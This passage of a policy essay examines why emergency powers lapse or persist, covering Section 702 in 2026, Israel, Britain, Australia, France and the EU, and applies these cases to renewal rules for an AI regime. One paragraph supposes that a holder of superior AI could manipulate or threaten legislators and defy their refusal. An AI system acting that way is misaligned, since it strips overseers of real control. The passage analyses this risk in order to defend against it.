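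Under Israel's temporary citizenship law of 2003, most Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza who married Israelis could not live with them in Israel. The Knesset kept renewing the law, usually for a year at a time, and Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud party had supported it in government. In June 2021 a coalition of eight parties with a one-seat majority replaced Netanyahu's government. The coalition included right-wing parties that wanted the law and an Arab party, Ra'am, that opposed it.

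The coalition agreed on a compromise to renew the law for six months and give some affected families a more secure status. Likud voted against it anyway, to show that the new government could not govern. Two Ra'am members abstained, and one member of the prime minister's own party voted against. The vote tied 59 to 59, so the law lapsed on 6 July. Most Knesset members belonged to parties that favoured the law, and in March 2022 the Knesset restored it with votes from the right-wing opposition.

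The bargaining model doesn't explain what happened in Israel because it assumes that legislators care only about the power itself. Likud also cared about who governed. An opposition party can vote against renewing a power it supports if the government will take most of the blame for the lapse.

### How Section 702 lapsed in 2026

Under Section 702, US agencies collect the electronic communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year. They also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for these messages without a warrant. Members of both parties have tried for years to require a warrant.

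In April 2024 Congress passed a two-year renewal, due to end in April 2026. That month a bipartisan group insisted on a warrant rule and forced the leadership to settle for a ten-day extension, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for a digital rights group. The House then passed a three-year renewal that stalled in the Senate, and Congress moved the end date to 12 June.

By the start of June a compromise seemed close. Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, had agreed with Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on intelligence, on a long-term renewal with some reforms but no warrant rule. In the model's terms, this was a power of perhaps 0.7.

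On 2 June President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no known national security experience and had sent the Justice Department mortgage fraud allegations against several people Trump regarded as enemies. An acting director could serve for at least 210 days without Senate confirmation, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). Democrats who had supported Section 702 for years now said they would let it lapse.

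Three days later the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the renewal. Seven Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats in voting no, and one Democrat, John Fetterman, voted yes. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that on 11 June the House voted 198 to 218 against a short extension with no changes, with seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against. The House then left for a recess, and the power lapsed the next day.

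The people who blocked the renewal wanted different things. The dissenting Republicans mostly wanted a warrant rule, whereas the Democratic leaders wanted Pulte gone. The votes suggest which dispute mattered more:

- If all seven Republican senators had switched sides, the motion would have had 54 votes. That is enough to win that vote but not enough to overcome a filibuster, so a deal with these Republicans would have failed without at least six more Democrats.
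- If 13 more Democratic senators had voted for the renewal, it would have reached 60 without any of the seven. Senator Chris Coons said that enough Democrats would support a long renewal if Trump met their concerns about Pulte, according to Roll Call's *Surveillance reauthorization stuck amid Trump’s Pulte pick* (2026).
- In the House, the 19 Republicans could have turned the vote into a majority for the extension, 217 to 199. The dispute over warrants was therefore enough to cause trouble there, even without Democratic help.

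Pulte's appointment thus looks decisive in the Senate. Its effect in the House is less clear, because many Democrats who opposed the short extension might have accepted it under another director. Members may also vote differently when they know a bill will fail.

A power's danger depends partly on who will use it, so the appointment was arguably part of the disagreement over the power itself, rather than a separate dispute attached to renewal like the phone companies' protection in 2008. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a strong supporter of Section 702, said that giving Pulte access to it would be like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". If Democrats thought the same legal text had become much more dangerous, their ideal had moved towards 0, and a slightly narrower text would not have regained their support.

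Trump nominated a permanent director, Jay Clayton, a few hours after the House vote, and the Senate confirmed him on 28 July by 51 to 47 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). That removed the Democrats' original objection, but Congress still did not renew the power. No Democrat had voted for Clayton, and *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying* (Silverio, 2026) reports that three prominent Democratic senators had said in July that they would refuse renewal even with him in charge.

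In June, Trump also posted that he would not approve a renewal without the SAVE America Act, an unrelated voting bill that lacked the votes to pass. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) attributes the lapse to this demand. But the posts seem to date from the days after 12 June, so they explain why the lapse continued better than why it began.

### Why nobody hurried to restore it

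Surveillance continued after the lapse under a special court's yearly approval, granted in March 2026 and expiring on 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over communications risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

Before the lapse, Himes warned that no court had tested whether the approval was enough by itself. The Republican chair of his committee worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits and stop cooperating. McDaniel found that people on all sides expected any legal challenge to fail. By July, legislators who had called renewal crucial were in no hurry to pass it. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that month that Congress had turned to other business, probably in part because the surveillance was continuing.

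The model can explain this if the fallback changes over time. A lapse leaves the power at about 0.8 in practice until March 2027, when it drops towards 0. A chamber with an ideal of 0.7 has no reason to accept 0.5 in June, because it can keep 0.8 for nine more months by waiting. A chamber with an ideal of 0.3 would gain from an immediate deal, but it has nothing to threaten the other side with until the following spring. The savings clause made the lapse safe, but it also removed much of the pressure to compromise.

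Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the new Congress will meet in January, about ten weeks before the court's approval ends. Baratta reports that Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, wants the outgoing Congress to act because the next one would pass "a very different 702". If the next Congress will offer them less, supporters of a broad power now have a strong reason not to wait.

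Himes and Warner were therefore pressing their Republican opponents to renew the power before their own party took over. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant rule, opposed renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them. In late November Congress had still not renewed Section 702. Neither side seemed to expect the power to disappear, and Himes was predicting how narrow the next version would be.

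### Party control and the power to block

The four lapses happened under quite different governments.

| Lapse | Who controlled the government | Why bargaining failed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2007 | A minority government | Members could not amend the resolution | Restored after six years |
| Protect America Act, 2008 | A Republican president and a Democratic Congress | Dispute over lawsuits against phone companies | Replaced after five months |
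| Israel, 2021 | A coalition with a one-seat majority | The opposition wanted to weaken the government | Restored after eight months |
| Section 702, 2026 | Republicans held the presidency and both chambers | Disputes over the intelligence chief and warrants | Still lapsed in late November 2026 |

Divided government, in the usual American sense, means that different parties control the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress. Only the 2008 lapse clearly fits this definition. Canada comes close, because the opposition parties together held a majority in the Commons. In the other two cases, the government had a nominal majority but could not rely on it.

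The earlier history of Section 702 is a better test because it includes renewals as well as a lapse. Congress renewed the power in 2012 and, after a gap of a few hours, in 2024, when different parties controlled the House and the presidency. With Republicans in control of the House, Senate and presidency, it renewed the power in 2018 but let it lapse in 2026. Four decisions are too few to show that divided government makes no difference, but they give no sign that it makes expiry more likely.

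"Enough actors able to block" does better because it describes all four lapses, but it risks being true by definition. Whenever a renewal vote fails, somebody was able to block it, so a useful predictor has to identify the blockers before the vote. Counting the bodies that can refuse isn't enough, because every Section 702 renewal had to get past the president, the two chambers and the Senate's 60-vote rule. In 2026, more of the people whose support was needed were willing to refuse.

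Forecasters would do better to start from the specific bill that legislators will vote on, identify the person whose vote it needs to pass, such as the 60th most willing senator, and estimate whether that person prefers the bill to a lapse. Oh proposes estimating this from how legislators voted on the original law and how the set of decisive people has changed since. That might have worked well for the new Congress of 2027, but it would have failed in June 2026, because one appointment changed the votes of the same senators between late May and early June.

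Party control still helps predict whether a power will expire, because the opposition is usually more willing to refuse renewal. A government that needs opposition votes can always lose them in a sudden dispute. But the two Republican groups that opposed Section 702 show that a party can itself be divided, and the Israeli coalition shows that a majority of one offers little protection.

Other cases fit the same pattern. Different parties controlled the House and Senate when the PATRIOT Act powers lapsed in 2020. The EU's scanning permission lapsed in April 2026 after the Parliament and Council disagreed, then returned in a narrower form. Powers that lapsed in Canada, in Israel, and in the United States in 2008 also came back. Disagreement seems much more likely to cause gaps and force changes than to end a power in practice. If nearly everyone with a vote wants some version of the power,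 they will eventually find one that passes.

### Building disagreement into an AI regime

Disagreement that depends on who won the last election may not survive the next. A law creating a central AI regime could make disagreement last longer by requiring consent to renewal from bodies that are likely to disagree. The table is based on a vote every two years, with each body having an independent 10 percent chance of refusing at each vote.

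| Whose consent renewal requires | Chance that one vote ends the regime | Chance that it survives ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One chamber | 10% | 59% |
| Two chambers | 19% | 35% |
| Two chambers and a majority of opposition members | 27% | 21% |
| All of five states | 41% | 7% |
| Any four of five states | 8% | 65% |
| Any three of five states | 1% | 96% |

The voting rule matters more than the number of voters. If five states must all agree to renew the regime, they are four times as likely as a single chamber to end it at a given vote, but if any three of them can renew it, they will almost never end it. These figures assume independent votes, which real votes would not be, but adding members can still make a regime either very easy or very hard to end, depending on the rule.

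**Two chambers.** The simplest arrangement is to require two chambers to agree to renewal, and many countries already have it. It does little when one party wins both chambers on the same day. It works better if voters choose the chambers at different times or by different methods, so one party is less likely to win both in a brief surge of support. Neither chamber should be able to extend the regime if the other fails to vote.

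**Opposition parties.** Renewal could require both a majority of the whole chamber and a majority of the members whose parties are outside the government. This rule would keep working even after a landslide. It is also aimed at the abuse people most fear from a national project, that a governing party will use it against its rivals. But a government could encourage a friendly party to stay formally in opposition and vote for renewal. Requiring 60 percent of all members, as in the proposal for a national project's monopoly, avoids arguments about who counts as the opposition but doesn't protect a very small opposition.

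The Israeli vote shows the opposite danger, that an opposition might end a justified halt to AI development because it expects voters to blame the government for what follows. The law could reduce this risk by scheduling a vote on a narrower regime immediately after any failed vote on the full one. Suppose the full regime is at 0.8 and the narrower one at 0.5. A chamber with an ideal of 0.3 would reject the first and accept the second. Legislators who wanted only to defeat the government could still vote against both, but they would find it harder to claim that they objected only to the regime's breadth.

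A scheduled second vote would also help moderate legislators. A member with an ideal of 0.6 would accept 0.8 if the alternative were nothing, but would reject it knowing that a vote on 0.5 came next. The resulting powers would therefore be narrower, even when most members wanted a regime. A narrower licensing authority, for example, might license only the largest training runs and require reports on the rest. Canada's law scheduled no second vote, and Parliament took six years to restore the powers.

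Renewal could require the agreement of several states. A foreign government is harder to pressure than a parliamentary minority because it has its own courts, money and intelligence services, and can withdraw staff and chips from a joint project. But five allies that depend on the United States for their defence would not make five independent judgements. The choice of members therefore matters more than their number, and the founders have a strong incentive to choose states likely to agree with them.

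Unanimity among states would also limit the regime to what its most reluctant member will accept. If the members' ideals are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and refusal means no regime, the broadest regime that all three will accept is 0.6. Adding a state with an ideal of 0.1 lowers this to 0.2. A state that wanted no limits on AI could end the regime by itself, or demand large concessions for staying. Requiring only four out of five states to agree would remove this veto, but the outvoted state might then leave and begin training its own models, so an international limit needs a way to deal with departures as well as voting rules.

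All of these arrangements need protection from unrelated disputes. A rule that legislators vote on renewal separately from other bills would have kept the SAVE America Act out of a Section 702 bill, although a president could still threaten a veto for any reason. The rule would not have prevented the dispute over Pulte. To avoid a similar dispute, an AI law could require the bodies that must renew the power to approve the head of the regime as well, and allow only a senior career official to serve as acting head, so that legislators would have accepted whoever holds the power before voting to renew it.

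A slow wind-down makes refusing to renew a power less dangerous, but Section 702 suggests it may also make refusing too easy. If a training limit stayed fixed for six months after a failed vote, neither side would lose much by waiting, and serious talks might begin only as the six months ran out. Loosening the limit slightly after two months would put some pressure on people who wanted to keep it, while leaving most of it in place during the talks.

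### When nobody is free to refuse

These rules work only if a body that refuses renewal can enforce its refusal. The holder of far superior AI might be able to prevent this. It could predict which legislators were wavering, tailor arguments or threats to each one, and offer favours that nobody else could match, such as medical treatments or military protection. It might also continue the project after a refusal. A chamber with an ideal of 0.3 would then no longer be choosing between 0.8 and 0. If it expected the project to continue at 0.8 however it voted, it might vote for renewal to avoid a confrontation it would lose. The votes would still take place on schedule, but nobody could tell from them whether anyone objected.

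Consent would be a stronger check if the bodies giving it also held something the project needed. Several states could each host part of its computing hardware. They could also encrypt the trained model and divide the key so that unlocking it required any four of five states. Each renewal would then unlock the model for another term. This would work only while the project had no usable copy elsewhere, and the model must be unlocked somewhere to run. Without AI advisers about as capable as the project's, the people giving consent could hardly judge what it told them. The early votes matter most, because none of this would restrain a project that had already become stronger than its members combined.

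Rivalry with another country could also remove the disagreement. In the model, a chamber prefers a power of 0.8 to none as soon as its ideal rises above 0.4. A modest scare is therefore enough to change the vote of a chamber that begins at 0.3, even if its ideal stays well below 0.8. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 to 1. If China seemed close to overtaking an American national AI project, Democrats and Republicans might compete to show that they supported it.

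A foreign threat doesn't always unite a legislature, though. The United States had entered a war with Iran in February 2026, and the administration had pressed Congress to renew its surveillance powers beforehand, according to Silverio. Congress let Section 702 lapse anyway. Members may have felt safe doing so because collection would continue, so the case doesn't show that they would have given up a power they thought the war effort needed.

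Rivalry has the opposite effect on an international limit that includes the rivals. The United States and China would have plenty to disagree about, and neither would want the other to control the regime for ever. Such a regime would be less likely than a national project to become permanent, but more likely to end while advanced AI was still unsafe. Letting any one member end the arrangement would suit a joint project to build powerful AI much better than a halt on building it, because ending the halt would allow everyone to race, which ending the project would not do.

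## Whether the power is seen to be little used

Only 12 exclusion orders were still in force in 1997, when Jack Straw revoked them. Legislators who disagree about a power in principle may still agree to let it expire if officials hardly use it, because ending it changes little.

### How low use can end a power

Suppose the health ministry has collected no phone-location records for ten months when its power comes up for renewal. The minister can warn that the epidemic may return, but members will ask how the ministry has managed without the records. Its staff will have moved to other work, so few will press for renewal, and nobody's routine will change if the power expires on 1 July. If the ministry were collecting records on 4,000 people a month, the minister could list the outbreaks it could no longer trace.

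Legislators can cite low use as a reason to let a power expire only if they know about it. If the ministry keeps the figure secret, the minister can call the power vital and nobody outside the ministry can check. Figures can also come out too late. In 2016 a House of Commons committee debated renewing the measures that had replaced control orders. The British government had published statistics on those measures only 90 minutes earlier. Opposition members do not seem to have seen the statistics, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

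Low use is also stronger evidence that a power is unnecessary when officials had many chances to use it. Australia made it a crime to enter certain areas abroad where terrorist groups were fighting. The Gilbert + Tobin Centre of Public Law (2017) pointed out that prosecutors had never used this offence, although they had charged about 50 people with terrorism or foreign-fighting offences since late 2014. The centre thought this was strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the offence was unnecessary.

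### Britain's 28-day limit

British police normally have at most four days to charge a suspect or let them go. For terrorism suspects the limit was seven days until January 2004, 14 days until July 2006 and then 28 days. Judges had to approve the longer periods, and the limit would fall back to 14 days unless both Houses of Parliament regularly renewed the 28-day limit. The Labour government had wanted 90 days, but MPs refused.

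The table's figures come from the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2010) and cover people arrested under the main terrorism power in England, Wales and Scotland.

| Year (April to March) | Arrests | Held 7 to 14 days | Held more than 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006/07 | 191 | 55 | 10 |
| 2007/08 | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| 2008/09 | 123 | 27 | 0 |
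| 2009/10 | 78 | 13 | 0 |

The 11 people held for more than 14 days were arrested in just three investigations. In 2006, police arrested nine of them over a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Police last used the full period that year, when they held six people for 27 to 28 days, then charged three and released three. The last person they held for more than 14 days was a suspect in the 2007 attacks on London and Glasgow, whom they charged after 19 days.

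The same figures help explain why the limit later fell to 14 days and no further. Police held 40 people for between seven and 14 days in the last two years the table covers, so they were regularly using that part of the power.

Low use alone did not end the 28-day limit. Parliament renewed it in 2009, when police had not needed it for about two years. The government changed in May 2010, when the Conservatives formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats and promised to reverse what they called a substantial erosion of civil liberties. Blackbourn's *Accountability, Counter-Terrorism and Civil Liberties* recounts that the new home secretary, Theresa May, said in July that she would prefer 14 days. She asked Parliament for one last six-month renewal while her department reviewed its anti-terrorism powers.

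The Home Office's *Review of Counter-Terrorism and Security Powers* (2011) concluded that police did not routinely need 28 days and that the limit should be 14. Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor whom May had asked to check that the review was fair, went further in his own *Review of Counter-Terrorism and Security Powers* (2011). He found that the evidence "failed to support a case" for 28 days and that such "paucity of use" hardly suggested a pressing need.

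The government announced its decision before publishing either report. On 20 January 2011 a minister, Damian Green, told MPs that it would let the limit lapse. The limit ended on 24 January, two days before the home secretary was due to present the review. In the Commons exchange, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2011), Labour's Ed Balls complained that the government had shown the House no evidence. The Conservative MP Dominic Raab replied that much of the evidence was already public, in the Home Office's statistical bulletins. Another Labour MP called the decision a "shabby political deal" to hold the coalition together. The evidence and coalition politics are both plausible explanations. The coalition had its own reasons to end the power, and the figures made it hard for Labour to say what the country would lose.

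The government had earlier misreported even these figures. In early July 2010 a minister told Parliament that police had held nobody for the full 28 days, when they had held six people for 27 to 28 days. May corrected the error during the renewal debate, according to a statement in Parallel Parliament (2010). The government's accounts of the results also conflict. The corrected statement records that courts convicted two of the three people charged after 27 to 28 days. But Macdonald reports that two of the three were suspects in the airliner plot, and that a judge stopped one case and a jury acquitted the other man, which leaves at most one conviction. The public could therefore see how often police had used the power, but could not tell whether it had done much good.

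### The case for keeping an unused power

Both sides used the low figures in their submissions to the Home Office review. Opponents of the 28-day limit argued that police did not need 28 days. Supporters replied that police were using an exceptional power responsibly, and that a larger or more complex plot might one day require it.

The supporters had a reasonable point about probability. If an investigation on the scale of the airliner plot happens once every five years on average, there is about an even chance of going three and a half years without one. The 28-day power went unused for roughly that long before it lapsed, which was weak evidence that police would never need it again.

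They may not have needed it even in 2006. The MP David Davis and the campaign group Liberty claimed that police had the evidence to charge one of the airliner suspects by the third day and another by the twelfth. Prosecutors disagreed, because a terrorism case can depend on many small pieces of evidence that make sense only together.

The value of keeping an unused power also depends on how quickly a legislature could restore it. In February 2011, the UK government published draft emergency legislation to restore the 28-day limit temporarily. Since police could still hold suspects for 14 days, Parliament would have up to two weeks to pass it after the first arrests. A committee of both Houses called this plan "unsatisfactory and unreliable", according to the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on pre-charge detention* (2011). It warned that Parliament might not be sitting, and that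 a debate during an investigation could prejudice a later trial. The government partly conceded, proposing that the home secretary could restore the limit by order, but only around a general election, when Parliament could not act (Parallel Parliament's *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate* (2011)).

Police seem to have managed without the longer limit. In the year to March 2012 they made 206 terrorism arrests and held nobody for more than seven days, according to the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2012).

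### Why Australia kept its unused power

ASIO's unused power to detain people for questioning lasted 17 years. When the government proposed it, a minister called the new warrants a last resort that ASIO would rarely use, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 3, 2025-26*. Supporters could therefore present disuse as a promise kept. Four years after Bret Walker advised parliament to end the power, his successor gave the same advice in *Certain Questioning and Detention Powers in Relation to Terrorism* (Gyles, 2016) and urged parliament to stop extending its end date. In 2018 a committee with members from both main parties also recommended repeal, partly because officials had other ways to deal with terrorism, according to ABC's *Scrap ASIO's ability to detain terror suspects for a week*. Parliament extended the powers in 2018 and 2019 before repealing detention in 2020.

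Australia used its power less than Britain did, so the amount of use cannot explain why Australia's lasted longer. The main difference is probably that Britain's government wanted its power to end and could let it expire by doing nothing, whereas Australian governments kept proposing extensions and the opposition kept supporting them. Blackbourn notes that terrorism was also in decline when the coalition took office in Britain, while the threat was growing when Australia extended its powers in 2014.

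The agencies also stood to lose different things if their powers expired. British police could still detain people for up to 14 days after the higher limit lapsed. ASIO's detention power shared an end date with its power to question people, which Walker had found useful, so ASIO would have lost both if parliament had let the date pass. ASIO told the 2018 inquiry that it would accept losing the detention power if it could compel people to attend questioning, according to The Canberra Times' *End ASIO's detention powers, parliamentary committee says*. Agencies sometimes volunteer to give up a power they have not used. In 2024 ASIO's head said the agency no longer needed its power to question teenagers, which it had never used (Region (2024)).

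Low use is therefore most likely to end a power when someone in government already wants it gone and the agency has another way to do its work. Canada's two powers and the American "lone wolf" power were also used rarely or never before they lapsed, but party opposition in Canada and the dispute over Section 215 in the United States did more to end them.

### Why an AI regime would rarely be idle

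Visible low use is the hardest of the five features to build into a central AI regime. British police could go for years without using the 28-day limit because it was an exception to their normal powers. A licensing authority would have to decide on every large training run. If it handled 200 applications a year, its staff and the companies' compliance teams would have jobs that depended on licensing. A national AI project would be in use whenever its data centres were running.

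Heavy use would not show that the regime was necessary. One British anti-terrorism power let police search people without suspecting them of anything. The Home Office review reports that these searches rose from about 42,000 in 2006/07 to over 250,000 in 2008/09, but led to no convictions for terrorism offences in Great Britain. Supporters said that the searches deterred terrorists. An AI authority that had never found a dangerous model could likewise say that its powers deterred companies.

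A regime that prevents every catastrophe looks much like one that guards against a danger that never existed. Suppose legislators think there is a 50 percent chance that large training runs are dangerous. If the runs are dangerous, the chance of a catastrophe within two years is 20 percent without the regime and 1 percent with it. If they are harmless, the chance is zero. Two years without a catastrophe should lower the legislators' estimate that the runs are dangerous to about 44 percent if there is no regime, but only to 49.7 percent if there is one.

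An international halt could have the opposite problem, because visible low use could end it early. If every country obeyed the halt, inspectors would find no violations and issue no orders. Opponents could then argue that it was unnecessary, even if countries were holding back only because of it. If the halt ended early as a result, that would be hard to undo.

### What an AI authority could count

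Legislators could still learn something from how often an authority intervened, as long as they counted interventions separately from routine approvals, although each of these figures can be manipulated.

| Figure | How the authority could raise it | How it could lower it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences refused | Reject applications over paperwork and approve them later | Privately advise companies to withdraw | Count withdrawals and resubmissions too |
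| Training runs stopped | Halt runs briefly over minor breaches | Ask companies to pause "voluntarily" | Count every long pause in data-centre logs |
| Emergency orders issued | Issue a separate order for each building | Get the same result by changing a licence | Count by incident, including licence changes |
| Incidents ordinary law would have missed | Describe minor faults as near-disasters | Leave out incidents that embarrass the authority | Have the independent reviewer judge a random sample |

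An authority that wanted to survive could present many refusals as proof of danger, or few refusals as proof that companies had learned to behave. Legislators should therefore decide what would count against renewal before they see the number of refusals.

A change in what the law covers can also obscure the trend in how often a power is used. Terrorism arrests in Great Britain rose from 250 in 2024 to 3,034 in 2025, according to the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026). Police made 2,779 of the 2025 arrests over support for one group, Palestine Action, which the government had banned in July. Without them, the total would have risen by five. The Home Office published these arrests separately, so readers could see why the total had risen. An AI authority that widens its definition of a training run should likewise publish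 its figures under both the old and new definitions.

Incidents that ordinary law would have missed are the most useful to count, because they bear directly on whether the regime is needed. If a company's employee stole a trained model, the police could already prosecute the theft. But if tests during training showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, ordinary law might not let anyone stop the run before it did harm. Many cases would be less clear, and the authority should not decide them itself. The independent reviewer could give a sample of incidents to lawyers and engineers who did not know how the authority had classified them.

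Refusals are harder to judge because nobody sees what the refused model would have done, but better algorithms might eventually let someone build a similar model with less computation. If the authority refused a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a run of 10²⁴ could reach about the same capability a year later, on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. Their proposal would allow that smaller run with approval and monitoring, so the reviewer could test the resulting model. If many such models turned out to be harmless, the earlier refusals had probably prevented little. If one was dangerous, the refusal had delayed it by about a year, but someone would now have built it. This comparison would stop working if the authority lowered its ceiling each year to keep up with better algorithms.

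The British approach would suit emergency powers better than it would suit licensing, since an authority might never need to seize a data centre. If the authority reported that its inspectors had found 30 serious breaches in two years and dealt with all of them without a seizure, legislators would know both how often officials had used the power and how often they could have used it, as with the British detention figures. Legislators could then let the seizure power lapse and keep a draft law ready to restore it.

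That would be safe only if the authority could keep a dangerous situation from getting worse while the legislature acted. Someone can copy a trained model in hours, much faster than most parliaments can pass a law. The authority could keep a permanent but narrow power to freeze a training run and block the transfer of its model for 14 days, after which the freeze would end unless the legislature extended it. Officials would still have to find the dangerous run before anyone copied the model.

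## Powers that end on paper and continue in practice

A power that officials hardly use can lapse without changing much. A power in daily use can also lapse in law but continue in practice, if the people who used it find another way to do the same thing. Officials may turn to a different law, have the legislature put the power into ordinary law, or keep applying orders made before the end date. Private companies may continue what they were doing under the power.

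### Another law takes over

In 1949 the US Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime controls on exports, set to expire in 1951. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) recounts that the Korean War and the Cold War led Congress to renew them for almost twenty years. From the 1970s, Congress often missed the renewal date. When the controls lapsed in 1976, President Ford continued them under the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act. Later presidents did the same under its successor, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency.

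The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in 1994. In November 2000, Congress revived it until 20 August 2001. Three days before it was due to expire, President Bush ordered its export controls to continue under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2002). The controls stayed in force under emergency powers until 2018, when Congress passed a replacement with no end date.

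Emergency powers were an imperfect substitute, since Congress had revived the Act in 2000 partly to increase the penalties for breaking the controls. But exporters still had to apply for licences under the same regulations. The lapse also gave Congress less say over the controls, which had rested on a law that Congress had to renew and now rested on an emergency that the president could continue with one notice a year. Most legislators wanted some form of export control, and the emergency removed the pressure to agree on one.

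A US president whose power to license AI training had lapsed could try something similar. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs. A president could also use IEEPA to restrict foreign customers' use of American computing. Neither law clearly allows a full licensing system, but together they might preserve much of one.

Congress could forbid this by making the AI law the only one under which officials may restrict training. In 1978 it tried this with surveillance by making the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the country. After September 2001, President Bush had the NSA intercept some of Americans' international communications without the warrants the Act required. His lawyers argued that Congress had permitted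 this when it authorised military force against al-Qaeda. An exclusivity rule therefore needs someone who will know when officials break it and can sue the government. AI companies could detect violations and sue more easily than people under secret surveillance, because an official who stops a training run has to tell the company.

### The exception becomes ordinary law

France declared a state of emergency after attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. The emergency law, which dated from the Algerian war, let the interior minister confine suspects to their homes for up to 12 hours a day. It also let prefects, the government's local representatives, order searches without a judge's approval. An emergency could last more than 12 days only if parliament agreed. Parliament extended this one six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017.

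Two days earlier, President Macron had signed a law that put versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. It let prefects set up security zones around public events, close places of worship that encouraged terrorism, and search homes, and it let the minister restrict suspects' movements. These powers were due to expire on 31 December 2020, but parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

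The new powers were weaker. A judge now had to approve a search in advance, and suspects could move freely within an area at least as large as their municipality. Officials carried out more than 4,000 searches during the emergency and far fewer under the new law. Ending the emergency therefore changed what the police did, but a researcher who recorded it simply as a lapse would miss the powers that survived. The new law probably made it possible to end the emergency, since few governments would want to give up every emergency power while attacks continued.

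A legislature ending a central AI regime might reasonably do the same, for example by closing a national project but keeping a permanent duty to report large training runs. To avoid keeping too many powers, it could vote separately on each one it moves into permanent law, with a published comparison of what officials could do before and after.

### Old orders and cases stay alive

Without a savings clause, a murder trial might collapse because the law behind the charges had lapsed, or a licensed shipment might become illegal halfway across the Atlantic. When Congress replaced the Export Administration Act in 2018, a transition section kept every existing rule, order and licence in effect until officials changed or revoked it.

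A savings clause can keep a lapsed law in use for decades. India's anti-terrorism law, TADA, expired in May 1995, but its savings clause let investigations and trials continue for acts committed while it was in force. A special court in Mumbai went on using the law to try people accused of the 1993 bombings there, which killed 257. Portugal extradited one of the accused, Abu Salem, in 2005, and the court sentenced him to life imprisonment in September 2017, more than 22 years after the law lapsed.

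The court was dealing with a single set of crimes, but the savings clause in the PATRIOT Act covers any foreign intelligence investigation that began before the lapse. An investigation of an organisation such as al-Qaeda can stay open indefinitely while agents add new suspects. Section 702 surveillance likewise continued in 2026 because a court had already given it a one-year approval.

An AI law should therefore list what continues after it expires and for how long. A company halfway through a training run needs to know whether its licence conditions still apply, and investigators may need time to finish a case about a concealed data centre. The law could allow a year for both and forbid officials from adding new companies or models to old cases.

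### Companies carry on

When the EU's permission to scan messages lapsed in April 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said in Google's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* that they would "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that this did not clearly commit them to scanning private messages. But *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that some large companies did keep scanning, relying on other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service.

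Germany's federal police had warned that reports of abuse would fall drastically without the permission. Their president described a noticeable fall after the lapse, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. But in June the police were still getting more than 10,000 reports a month from the American clearing house that collects them from internet companies. The number had fallen slightly, but the police told Meister that it often fluctuated and that they could find no concrete link to the lapse.

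An earlier gap had a much larger effect. When EU privacy law first covered these services in December 2020, reports from EU accounts fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks, according to IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026). IWF, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, supports scanning. Facebook switched off its scanning in the EU during that gap, while Google and Microsoft continued theirs. In 2026 Facebook's owner, Meta, joined the companies that promised to continue, which probably explains much of the difference between the two gaps.

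The companies were taking a legal risk by scanning messages without the permission. In Tar's *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone'* (2026), lawyers described their position as a "gray area". The IWF maintains that EU law does not explicitly prohibit this scanning. EU legislators took a stricter view in the law that restored the permission, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). They wrote that companies could no longer rely on general data protection law to scan messages, and that having scanned before was not enough to justify doing so now.

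Officials lose their authority to act when a government's own power lapses, but the lapse of a permission brings back the old prohibition, which changes little unless a regulator enforces it. Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate and punish anyone, and the companies had good reason to think the permission would come back.

An AI regime might create similar permissions, for example by letting cloud companies inspect their customers' computing jobs for unlicensed training. After the regime ended, the companies would still have the inspection software and might find it commercially useful. The law would need to require a named regulator to check that the inspections have stopped, and to fund that work.

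People may also keep following a lapsed law when they have no legal or commercial reason to. Fagan (2013), in *After the sunset*, argues that expired temporary laws can still affect how people and organisations behave, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. *Law and the Limits of Government* examines these lasting effects through social norms. Suppose a city bans smoking in restaurants for two years. When the ban lapses, some smokers will still go outside because they have come to think smoking indoors is rude, and restaurants that threw out their ashtrays may not buy new ones.

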